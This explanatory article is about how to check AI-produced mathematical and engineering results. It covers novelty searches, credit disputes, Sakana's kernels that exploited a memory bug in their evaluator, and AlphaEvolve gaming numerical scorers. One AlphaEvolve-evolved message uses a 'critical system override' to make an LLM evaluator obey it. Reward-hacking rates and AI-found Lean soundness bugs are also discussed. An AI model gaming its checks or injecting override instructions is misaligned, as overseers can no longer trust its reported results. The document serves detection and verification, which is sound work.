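- Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- An example that Marshall Hall published in 1947 disproves the conjecture in Problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later.

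A search therefore has to cover the mathematical content as well as the problem's name. A searcher can restate the result in the vocabulary of neighbouring fields, look for a stronger theorem that implies it, and search separately for the main step of the proof. Language models are good at this, as the October 2025 episode showed. Igor Pak of UCLA told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT finds references and connections that Google Scholar misses because Google Scholar doesn't search by meaning. The best people to ask next are those who wrote the closest earlier papers. When Feng and colleagues circulated their solutions privately among outside experts, their count of meaningful results fell again.

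If an earlier solution exists, the system may have looked it up, reproduced it from its training data, or worked out the answer independently. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's logs for three rediscovered solutions and found no sign that it had copied them during the task. Because a transcript doesn't show what a model learned in training, they could not rule out that Aletheia had absorbed the ideas then, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

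A careful search that finds nothing doesn't prove a result is new, and Feng and colleagues treat their own classification as an upper bound on novelty. Readers can at most ask for a clear account of where people searched and what related work they found. Barreto and a collaborator, Liam Price, provided a better example ten days after the mistake over Problem 333, when they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, on when certain products of factorials divide others. Nobody found an earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) has a section on related literature and provenance, names the person who searched the literature, and acknowledges that the proof strategy is close to earlier divisibility results. The resulting claim is narrower than "AI invents a new method" but much easier to defend.

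### The August 2026 dispute over credit

A new theorem can rest on old ideas. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians soon objected to how OpenAI had presented two of the results.

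One OpenAI result improves the upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Miller argued that this was plagiarism and seemed "completely systematic".

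The other result concerns groups, which are sets of objects with a rule for combining them, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. No one had known of a group that wasn't sofic, and Astra's proof established that one exists. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge found that the key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019, so human work on the problem had not stalled. Fournier-Facio mainly criticized the publicity, and accepted that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper.

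The Rényi Institute (2026), a mathematics institute in Budapest, supports that distinction. The proof uses a theorem by Gábor Kun, who works at the institute, and another by Kun and Andreas Thom. The institute confirms that the manuscript names both theorems as principal inputs. Kun's theorem breaks an approximation of a group into separate pieces. The new part, according to the institute, is Astra's method for matching these pieces and extracting a single approximation to which the Kun–Thom theorem applies.

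OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and planned small updates to the paper that week. But the mathematicians had complained about credit, and none of those the magazine quoted had called the results false. All ten results had Lean certificates, although SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that mathematicians still needed to confirm that the formal statements matched the open problems.

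The dispute affects what the results show about Astra. The claim of "no progress for a decade" implies that the model broke a deadlock by itself, but in the sofic result, it combined recent theorems in a way that experts had not. That is still a substantial achievement, and Thom called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

Two later allegations concerned unpublished work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the argument that followed over whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. The mathematician Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about progress that Buckmaster and a colleague, Alpöge, had made on a related problem,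 and had then adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said the model had solved the related problem independently and by totally different means. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

Thom asked publicly whether private ChatGPT sessions had contributed to the training data behind the sofic result. OpenAI had not publicly addressed those posts when Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reported on them. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they can check the proofs but not whether the model found them without help from those sessions. For the October release, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians. It published the results with procedures for revising papers and correcting citations, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

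### Plagiarism in AI-written research proposals

Novelty is harder to judge for a research idea, because there is no exact theorem to look for in earlier papers. In 2024 Si and colleagues found that experts rated AI-written research proposals as more novel than proposals by people. The experts saw a mix of both and had no particular reason to suspect copying.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 language-processing researchers to assume that 50 AI-written documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. Thirty-six were proposals newly generated with Si and colleagues' method, on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were showcase examples, four from Si and colleagues and ten from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers. The experts scored each document's similarity to earlier work from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matched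 one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit.

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. The total was 18, or 36%, when cases in which the authors could not be reached were included. Five of the 14 showcase examples were among the confirmed cases.

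The experts had limited time, so they may have missed some copying. The study doesn't show that AI systems plagiarise more than people do, because it included no human-written proposals, and experts with the same instructions might have found borrowing in those too. It still shows that a high novelty rating from experts who aren't looking for a source is weak evidence of originality.

Automatic novelty checks did badly. The system that generated the proposals searched an academic database for similar papers, picked the ten closest, and had a language model compare each with the proposal. This removed only about 1% of proposals, and the documents that experts later scored 5 had passed it. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) criticizes The AI Scientist's check for relying on keywords and for treating an idea as new if the check reaches no decision. An independent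 evaluation found that The AI Scientist had classified micro-batching, a well-established technique for training neural networks, as novel.

Later studies found that AI judges also tend to overrate the novelty of AI-written ideas. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared AI judges with human experts on model-generated research questions. The AI judges consistently rated the questions as highly novel, but the experts disagreed. Many of the questions were narrow or closely tied to their source papers, and the judges often missed this unless the researchers tested for it explicitly.

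*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared the scores AI judges gave to hypotheses by AI and by scientists. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the scientists' hypotheses 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36, respectively. The experts' ratings did not support scoring the AI hypotheses higher.

A language model is therefore more useful for finding possible sources than for showing that none exist. If it names an earlier paper, a reader can compare the methods, but has no similar way to check its claim that an idea is new.

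## Check the program that produced the score

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released GPU kernels written by its AI system, and reported that some ran up to 100 times faster than standard ones. It apologised within days, because the system had exploited a bug in the company's scoring program. Catching the error required testing that program, since wording the claim exactly and searching the literature would not have revealed it.

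### The AI CUDA Engineer

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translated operations from PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, into CUDA, Nvidia's lower-level language for programming GPUs. A loop much like AlphaEvolve's then tried to make the resulting GPU programs, called kernels, faster. Language models proposed four new versions at a time, and the evaluator dropped any whose output differed from PyTorch's. The system then gave the models up to five of the correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and prompted them for better ones.

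The operations came from KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark with 250 tasks. Sakana reported kernels at least as fast as ordinary PyTorch on 186 of them. The median speedup was 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. Clark, in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's much larger headline claim of speedups as high as 10 to 100 times.

Users on X tested the kernels, and one reported that a kernel with a supposed 150-fold speedup ran three times slower than PyTorch. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, mentions the slowdown and reports that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle error in the code.

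Sakana's evaluator ran the PyTorch reference first, then the new kernel, and compared their outputs. Another user exposed the exploit by running the new kernel first. It failed the comparison, whereas a genuine kernel gives the same answer in either order.

The order mattered because PyTorch reuses GPU memory without erasing it. When a program finishes with a block of memory, PyTorch keeps the block and gives it to the next program that requests memory. The reference had left the correct answer in such a block, and the new kernel received the same block for its own output. The kernel could skip much of the calculation, and the evaluator would find the old answer there and mark it correct. When the kernel ran first, the reference had not yet left an answer in memory.

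*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes Sakana's correction, which confirmed that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and so avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. The company also found other kinds of exploits, said it had made the evaluator more robust, and promised a revised paper. In a Nikkei Asia interview summarised in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha said he expected the true gains to be closer to 10% to 100%. The original median of 1.34 times, a 34% gain, was already in that range.

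Seven months later the company published a follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which reports an average speedup of 3.13 times for a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. Without the tasks that had exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the fake speedups were between 50 and 120 times, and a few that large can greatly raise an average. For example, if 190 kernels run 1.5 times faster and ten fake ones appear to run 50 times faster, the average is 3.9 but the median is still 1.5. Readers should therefore ask for the median and the full list of results.

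### How a kernel can fake its speed

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* has since described four common tricks that the lab and others have seen. The table adds a test for each.

| What the submission does | Why it passes | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls an existing library instead of containing a new kernel | The library returns the right answer | Search the code for library calls |
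| Contains a new kernel but never runs it | A simpler routine elsewhere in the code does the work | Record which kernels the GPU runs |
| Calculates nothing and returns reused memory | The memory still holds the reference answer | Run the submission first, or overwrite the memory beforehand |
| Works outside the timed period | The timer stops before the GPU has finished | Make the timer wait for all work on the GPU |

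The timing trick is possible because a computer's main processor sends requests to the GPU and carries on without waiting for the work to finish. A timer that stops right after a request is sent measures only the time taken to send it. GPUs also keep several queues of work, called streams, so a kernel can do its calculation in one stream while the timer measures another.

Some kernels pass without any trick because the task is badly designed. When METR reviewed KernelBench, it removed 43 tasks, including some whose answers hardly depended on the input. One such calculation was the mean of a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The mean of n such fractions is always 1/n, so a kernel can return that constant without reading its input and always be correct. Other tasks had outputs close to zero. If the right answers are around 0.005 and the evaluator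 allows an error of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. The Stanford group repaired most of the flawed tasks but kept some operations METR had objected to, since real neural networks use them.

Test inputs can also cover too narrow a range. The original version of KernelBench drew its inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, where values above 6 almost never occur. Suppose a kernel computes e^x for each input in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, without the usual safeguard against large values. It fails once x passes about 89, because the result is too large for the format, but inputs from that distribution will never reveal the failure. The new version can also draw inputs from other distributions, including the lognormal, which produces a few dozen values above 89 in every ten million.

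Another problem is that starting a kernel takes a fixed time, typically a few microseconds, which made up most of the measurement on some very short tasks. One of these tasks, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 0.013 milliseconds on an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. The group made the input larger, so the task now takes about 7 milliseconds and the starting time hardly matters. The group aimed for 1 to 15 milliseconds on every task in the benchmark's first two levels.

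The Stanford group warns that after it patches known exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect. It recommends inspecting any output with a high score. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) shows a way to do this with a large archive. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest supposedly correct kernel that Sakana had published and reviewed its code. If the kernel gamed the test or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest, until one passed. Starting with the fastest makes sense because a search that selects for high scores leaves its exploits among the fastest kernels. However, the researchers did not run the kernels, so they relied on Sakana's speed measurements for the ones they accepted.

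### Compare the speed with physical limits

Some false speeds are higher than the hardware can reach. Suppose an operation has to read 1 GB of data and write another 1 GB, on a GPU that can move 2 TB per second to and from its main memory. Moving 2 GB takes at least 1 millisecond. If the scoring program reports 0.05 milliseconds, that time must be wrong, because the GPU would have had to move 40 TB per second.

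Arithmetic takes time too. The Stanford group works out the limit for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100:

- **Calculation.** Each entry of the answer takes about 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions, so the whole product takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion operations. The GPU can do at most 990 trillion per second at the precision in question, which gives 0.138 milliseconds.
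- **Memory.** Reading the two matrices and writing the third moves about 96 MB. At 3.35 TB per second, this takes 0.029 milliseconds.

The GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the limit is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds. Real kernels don't keep the hardware at its peak throughout, and the group suggests looking closely at any kernel that comes very near the limit.

Anyone with the hardware's specification sheet can do this check in a few minutes, without seeing the kernel's code. The check assumes that all the counted work is necessary. For example, a kernel that correctly returns 1/n for the mean of a softmax can beat the limit for computing the softmax. Small inputs may also stay in the GPU's cache, a fast memory of some tens of megabytes, so a repeated run might not fetch them from main memory again.

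The check also misses modest exploits. If a trick cuts the measured time from 3 milliseconds to 1.5 and the fastest possible time is 0.5, the result still looks possible.

A large speedup can also come from a slow reference. Lange and colleagues' original paper reported speedups of at least 50 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. Multiplying by it only rescales the rows of the other matrix. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, this takes about 17 million multiplications, whereas a routine that multiplies out all the zeros does 137 billion operations. If the reference multiplied out the zeros, the speedup could be real but poor evidence that the system writes good kernels. The follow-up paper lists inefficient references among KernelBench's flaws.

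### How AlphaEvolve exploited mathematical evaluators

Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve have had to repair their scoring programs too. Georgiev and colleagues mostly ran the system in "search mode", where each program in the population searches for a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points. The program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and it gets the score of the best object it finds. One call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. No one looks at most of them, and a flaw in the evaluator can produce a false result by letting through just one bad candidate.

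Many of the results held up when checked, and AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known result on only eight of the 67 problems. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a team member, told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team needed a day or two. For one problem, AlphaEvolve placed 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three of them form an isosceles triangle, two more points than the previous record. A program can easily confirm this because the points have whole-number coordinates, which lets it compare squared distances exactly, and about 680,000 comparisons cover every possible triangle.

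The team had much less success with the first problem they tried. They wanted a function that made a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible. The best known function scored about 0.37, and earlier mathematicians had proved that none could score above 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually found a very irregular function that exploited the estimation method and got an impossibly high score.

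For example, a program might estimate the area under a curve by averaging its height at 1,000 points. If a function has a thin spike of height 1 at each of those points and a height of 0 in between, the program estimates its area as 1, though its true area is almost zero. The team later preferred step functions with fixed step widths, whose areas are simple sums. Any score above the proved maximum of 0.411 had to be an error, just as a measured speed above a GPU's limits would be.

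Other exploits relied on degenerate shapes. Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place. The team then divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. In a polygon one unit across, shrinking a side to 0.001 multiplies the penalty by a million. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, but none with four.

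In another problem, seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width all had to touch one another. Nearly parallel cylinders can seem to touch so far away that rounding errors hide a gap, so the team required every contact to lie inside a cube 100 units wide. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of seven with a total squared error of about 10⁻²³, small enough for known methods to turn the arrangement into a proof. For eight cylinders, the error never fell below 0.003.

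The team also tried the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. A scoring program that checks the sofa's position only at separate moments will miss a sofa that passes through a wall between checks. The team's program therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best known sofa.

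In a logic puzzle, the player had to find a prize by questioning guards who might lie. A cheap language model played the guards as part of the evaluator. AlphaEvolve evolved a message that announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth, and it got a perfect score. Simple arithmetic checks would not help here, because the model followed instructions from the player it was supposed to test.

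Repairs like these can take most of a project's time. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, which used AlphaEvolve for a problem in geometry, the researchers spent longer on the test cases, penalties and stopping rules than on anything else. They had to work out when a perfect score came from weak tests or faulty scoring. Anyone judging such a result should ask what the original evaluator looked like, which exploits turned up, and whether the final score comes from the repaired version.

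### Why exact and interval arithmetic are safer

Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere from 0 to 1, and the evaluator tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Take

f(x) = (x − 0.55)² − 0.001

The function equals −0.001 at x = 0.55. At the two nearest test points, 0.5 and 0.6, it equals 0.0025 − 0.001 = 0.0015, and it is larger at all the others, so it passes.

Interval arithmetic avoids this by calculating with ranges of numbers. If x is between 0.5 and 0.6, then x − 0.55 is between −0.05 and 0.05, and its square is between 0 and 0.0025. So f(x) is between −0.001 and 0.0015. This range includes negative numbers, so the evaluator does not certify the function. If the last term were +0.001, the range would be 0.001 to 0.0035, which would prove that the function is positive on that whole interval. Ten such calculations cover the interval from 0 to 1.

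The method can reject a positive function. For example, x² − x + 0.3 is never below 0.05, but for x between 0.5 and 0.6, interval arithmetic puts x² between 0.25 and 0.36 and −x between −0.6 and −0.5, giving a total between −0.05 and 0.16. The range is too wide because the calculation lets the two x's take different values. With pieces of width 0.01, every range stays above zero and the function passes. An evaluator of this kind won't accept a bad candidate, though it may need more computing time to accept a good one.

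Testing on a finer grid is a weaker remedy, though it can be enough when there is a limit on how fast the function can change. Georgiev and colleagues searched for polynomials with coefficients of 1 or −1 whose size stays nearly constant around a circle of radius 1. They sampled points on the circle during the search and more points afterwards. Such a polynomial of degree 100 can't change faster than 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units per unit of distance. With a million evenly spaced points, every place on the circle is within about 0.000003 of a sample, so the polynomial's value there differs from the sampled one by less than 0.02, which is small compared with its typical size of about 10.

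Rounding is another source of error. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a computer that adds 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracts 10¹⁶ gets 0. An optimiser can exploit this by choosing large numbers that nearly cancel. Exact arithmetic stores fractions as pairs of whole numbers and gets 1, but it is slower. In a search related to sphere packing, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point evaluator, which they called "leaky", with a slower one that used exact fractions.

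A good compromise is to search with the fast evaluator and certify the best result with the exact one. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) did this for omega, the exponent that describes how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3, so omega is at most 3, and researchers have spent decades lowering that upper bound.

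AlphaEvolve rewrote the optimisation program, and each version ran for about five hours on one GPU and returned a bound on omega.

The researchers then checked the best solution separately by rounding its numbers to fractions and recalculating everything exactly. Logarithms usually can't be written as fractions, so they replaced each one with a fraction slightly too large or slightly too small, whichever made the claim harder to satisfy. For example, someone who needs to show that the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.69314…, is below some quantity can safely use 0.6932, because if the larger number is below that quantity, the true one is too. A solution that relied on exploiting rounding errors in the search would have failed this check.

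### Longer searches produce more false gains

The risk of reward hacking grows as a search continues. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, measured this across three leading models and five agent set-ups. The agents improved code step by step and could see their scores on a public set of tests. The researchers hid a second, more realistic set from them and counted an attempt as reward hacking if the public score rose and the hidden score did not.

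By that measure, 73.8% of the attempts on KernelBench and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, were reward hacking. The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100. These figures include code that merely overfitted the public tests, so they don't measure how often an agent deliberately cheated. But a rising public score often didn't reflect real improvement, and readers should ask how many optimisation steps came before the reported result.

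The researchers also had agents stop and criticise their own work, either at random or after a sudden jump in the score. This cut the hacking rate on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench and made matters worse in some set-ups. Hidden tests gave clearer results. Developers can also strengthen the evaluator before the search begins. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, using an automated attack-and-repair loop.

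### False alarms

A reviewer who expects exploits will sometimes flag legitimate code as cheating. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* describes a programmer's experience with a public challenge from METR, in which people write a fast GPU kernel and an AI system checks it for reward hacking. Working with Claude, the programmer added the setting num_stages=2 to a correct kernel. This ordinary option lets a GPU fetch the next data while it works on the current data. The kernel passed every correctness test, and the AI reviewer called it legitimate in its written comments. The challenge still reported reward hacking and barred the kernel from the leaderboard.

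The flagged kernel's score wasn't suspicious. It processed about 423,000 elements per second, slightly fewer than the 430,000 of the programmer's starting version. The account comes only from the programmer and doesn't establish why the detector flagged the kernel, but the written review contradicted the verdict, which suggests a fault in the detector.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when a detector is fairly good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 kernels contain exploits, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean kernels. It flags 45 kernels with exploits and about 48 clean ones, so just over half of its flags are wrong.

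AI code reviewers make more errors than that. Lange and colleagues built three for their follow-up paper, each to look for a different kind of fault in kernels. Their accuracy was 82% for code that would not compile, 80% for memory errors and 73% for wrong numerical results, on sets where guessing would score 50%. They used the reviewers to choose which kernels to test on a GPU first. This is reasonable because the GPU test catches bad kernels that the reviewers miss, and a wrong rejection loses only one candidate.

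An accusation of reward hacking needs its own evidence. The user who swapped the order of Sakana's programs was testing a specific explanation, and the result differed from what a legitimate kernel would have produced. A strange-looking setting or a surprisingly high score is a reason to run such a test. If the code stays fast and gives correct answers with fresh memory, new inputs and a second timer, the reviewer should drop the accusation.

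A search that falls short of the expected result can still be right. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to study an inequality about polynomials whose roots add up to zero. They believed that, for polynomials of degree 5, the smallest constant that would make one version of the inequality true was 0.6, and they asked AlphaEvolve for examples that would rule out anything smaller. The search could rule out constants only up to about 0.543. The expected constant was wrong, though it would have been easy to blame the gap on a weak search.

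When the team examined the polynomials, they found a mistake in their own reasoning. Their figure required real roots of equal size, such as 1, 1, −1 and −1. An odd number of such roots can't add up to zero, so no polynomial of degree 5 could reach 0.6. The team proposed a corrected inequality for odd degrees, and another mathematician, Tang, later proved it.

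## Check a counterexample or a machine-verified proof

Some results are hard to find but so easy to check that a reader needs no scoring program. On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about polynomials. Anthropic's model Claude Fable had done work that led to it. The counterexample consists of three formulas, and anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can confirm it by hand. Most proofs are far longer, and mathematicians increasingly use software to check them. That software also has bugs, and AI systems found several in 2026.

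### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map in three dimensions turns a point (x, y, z) into three new numbers, each a polynomial in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant, which is computed from the nine partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map has an inverse near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a single inverse for the whole space, also made of polynomials.

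A map that sends two different points to the same place has no inverse. A counterexample therefore needs a constant, non-zero determinant and two points with the same image. Terence Tao writes the map out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With P, Q and R for the three outputs, it is

P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

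Expanding the determinant directly is tedious, but a substitution shortens the work. Wherever x isn't zero, let u = 1 + xy and r = 5 − 3u − x²z. The formulas then simplify to

P = (u + u² − ru³)/x²

Q = (2 + 4u − 3ru²)/x

R = xr

The nine derivatives with respect to x, u and r are:

| | x | u | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −2(u + u² − ru³)/x³ | (1 + 2u − 3ru²)/x² | −u³/x² |
| Q | −(2 + 4u − 3ru²)/x² | (4 − 6ru)/x | −3u²/x |
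| R | r | 0 | x |

The determinant of this table has two parts, one for each non-zero entry in the bottom row. The entry r contributes

(−3ru² − 2ru³ + 3r²u⁴)/x³

and the entry x contributes

(2 + 3ru² + 2ru³ − 3r²u⁴)/x³

Everything cancels except 2/x³. The substitution introduces a factor of x × (−x²) = −x³, because u changes x times as fast as y, and r changes −x² times as fast as z. Multiplying 2/x³ by this factor gives −2. The substitution fails where x = 0, but the original determinant is a polynomial, and a polynomial that equals −2 wherever x isn't zero must also equal −2 where x is zero.

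The second property takes only arithmetic. Tao gives three points with the same image:

| Point | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points, so the map has no inverse and the conjecture is false in three dimensions.

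Finding the map was much harder. Tao points out that a determinant of this kind could have more than a thousand non-constant terms, all of which have to cancel, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the map. Mathematicians later worked out an explanation, though a reader doesn't need it to accept the counterexample. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic polynomial with three different roots can be factored this way in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor, and the three points come from these factorisations.

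Confirming that the example meets the conjecture's conditions is still worthwhile. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 counts as 0, the polynomial x + x² has derivative 1 + 2x = 1 and equals 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. The conjecture excludes number systems like this one, so the polynomial is not a counterexample. Alpöge's map works with ordinary numbers, which the conjecture covers.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the map with Isabelle, a proof assistant unrelated to Lean. They extended it to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. Their result doesn't cover the two-dimensional case, which Tao described as still open.

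### What Lean checks and what a reader must trust

Few theorems can be checked by substituting three points. For the rest, the most thorough check available is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines this as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer.

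In Lean, a proof is a data structure that records every inference. A person, an AI system or an automatic search routine can produce it by any method. The proof kernel, a comparatively small program, accepts it only if each inference follows one of a fixed set of rules. For example, to prove that the square of an even number n is even, the proof must give a number m and show that n² = m + m. If n = k + k, then m = 2k² works, and the kernel can confirm the equation from the definitions of addition and multiplication. If m were wrong, the proof would fail at that step. The kernel checks only the inferences, so adding a persuasive explanation has no effect.

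The kernel checks a proof of a formal statement, which can differ from the problem people care about, as Erdős Problem 124 showed. The code can also omit a paper's main theorem altogether. Kevin Buzzard discusses the results that OpenAI released in October 2026 in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds about 38 with this omission. One of those papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems.

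A formal statement can look right but mean something else because of the definitions it uses. For example, a Lean file can redefine the natural numbers or addition and then prove something that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends using the statements in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, because Mathlib's maintainers have checked their versions of several famous problems.

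A proof also depends on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three. Propositional extensionality treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the quotient axiom lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, and the axiom of choice picks an element from any non-empty collection. Anyone can declare more axioms, including false ones. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will compile the file with a warning. A command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on shows any added axioms and any use of "sorry", which Lean records as an axiom.

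Finally, the reader has to trust the proof assistant itself. A soundness bug lets it accept a false statement, and one such bug in the kernel is enough to prove anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction.

How much of this a reader needs to check depends on where the proof came from. Lean's documentation distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. A proof can belong there even if the AI system that wrote it didn't intend to deceive anyone. A system that keeps revising a file until Lean accepts it is searching for whatever Lean will accept, much as AlphaEvolve searched for whatever its scoring programs would reward.

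### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that the axiom list was empty. The file also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

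Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", a statement that is never true. The short version no longer used the Collatz conjecture, which showed that the problem was in Lean. The same trick could just as easily have produced a "proof" of the conjecture that the file claimed to disprove.

The bug was that when the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it didn't check the types of parameters that the inner definition declared but never used. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report, according to their account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They described the bug as an error in the program, not in the logic behind Lean.

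Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had left out. But the old copy had a different bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey's project had fixed a week before the Lean report. The "disproof" exploited both bugs. Lean's kernel never inspected one part of it, and the old nanoda inspected that part but wrongly accepted it. The current version of nanoda would have rejected it.

Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them. Brossard quotes Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, who expected more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

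Two checkers with unrelated bugs would seldom both accept the same accidental error. But a system that can run both as it works can keep searching until it finds a proof that passes both. Nobody has established that this happened in the Collatz case, but a reader should allow for it whenever an AI system had access to the checkers.

Checkers can also share a bug. Lean4lean is a separate kernel, but its code for handling these definitions is a port of the official kernel's, so it had the same fault.

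### More bugs that AI systems found

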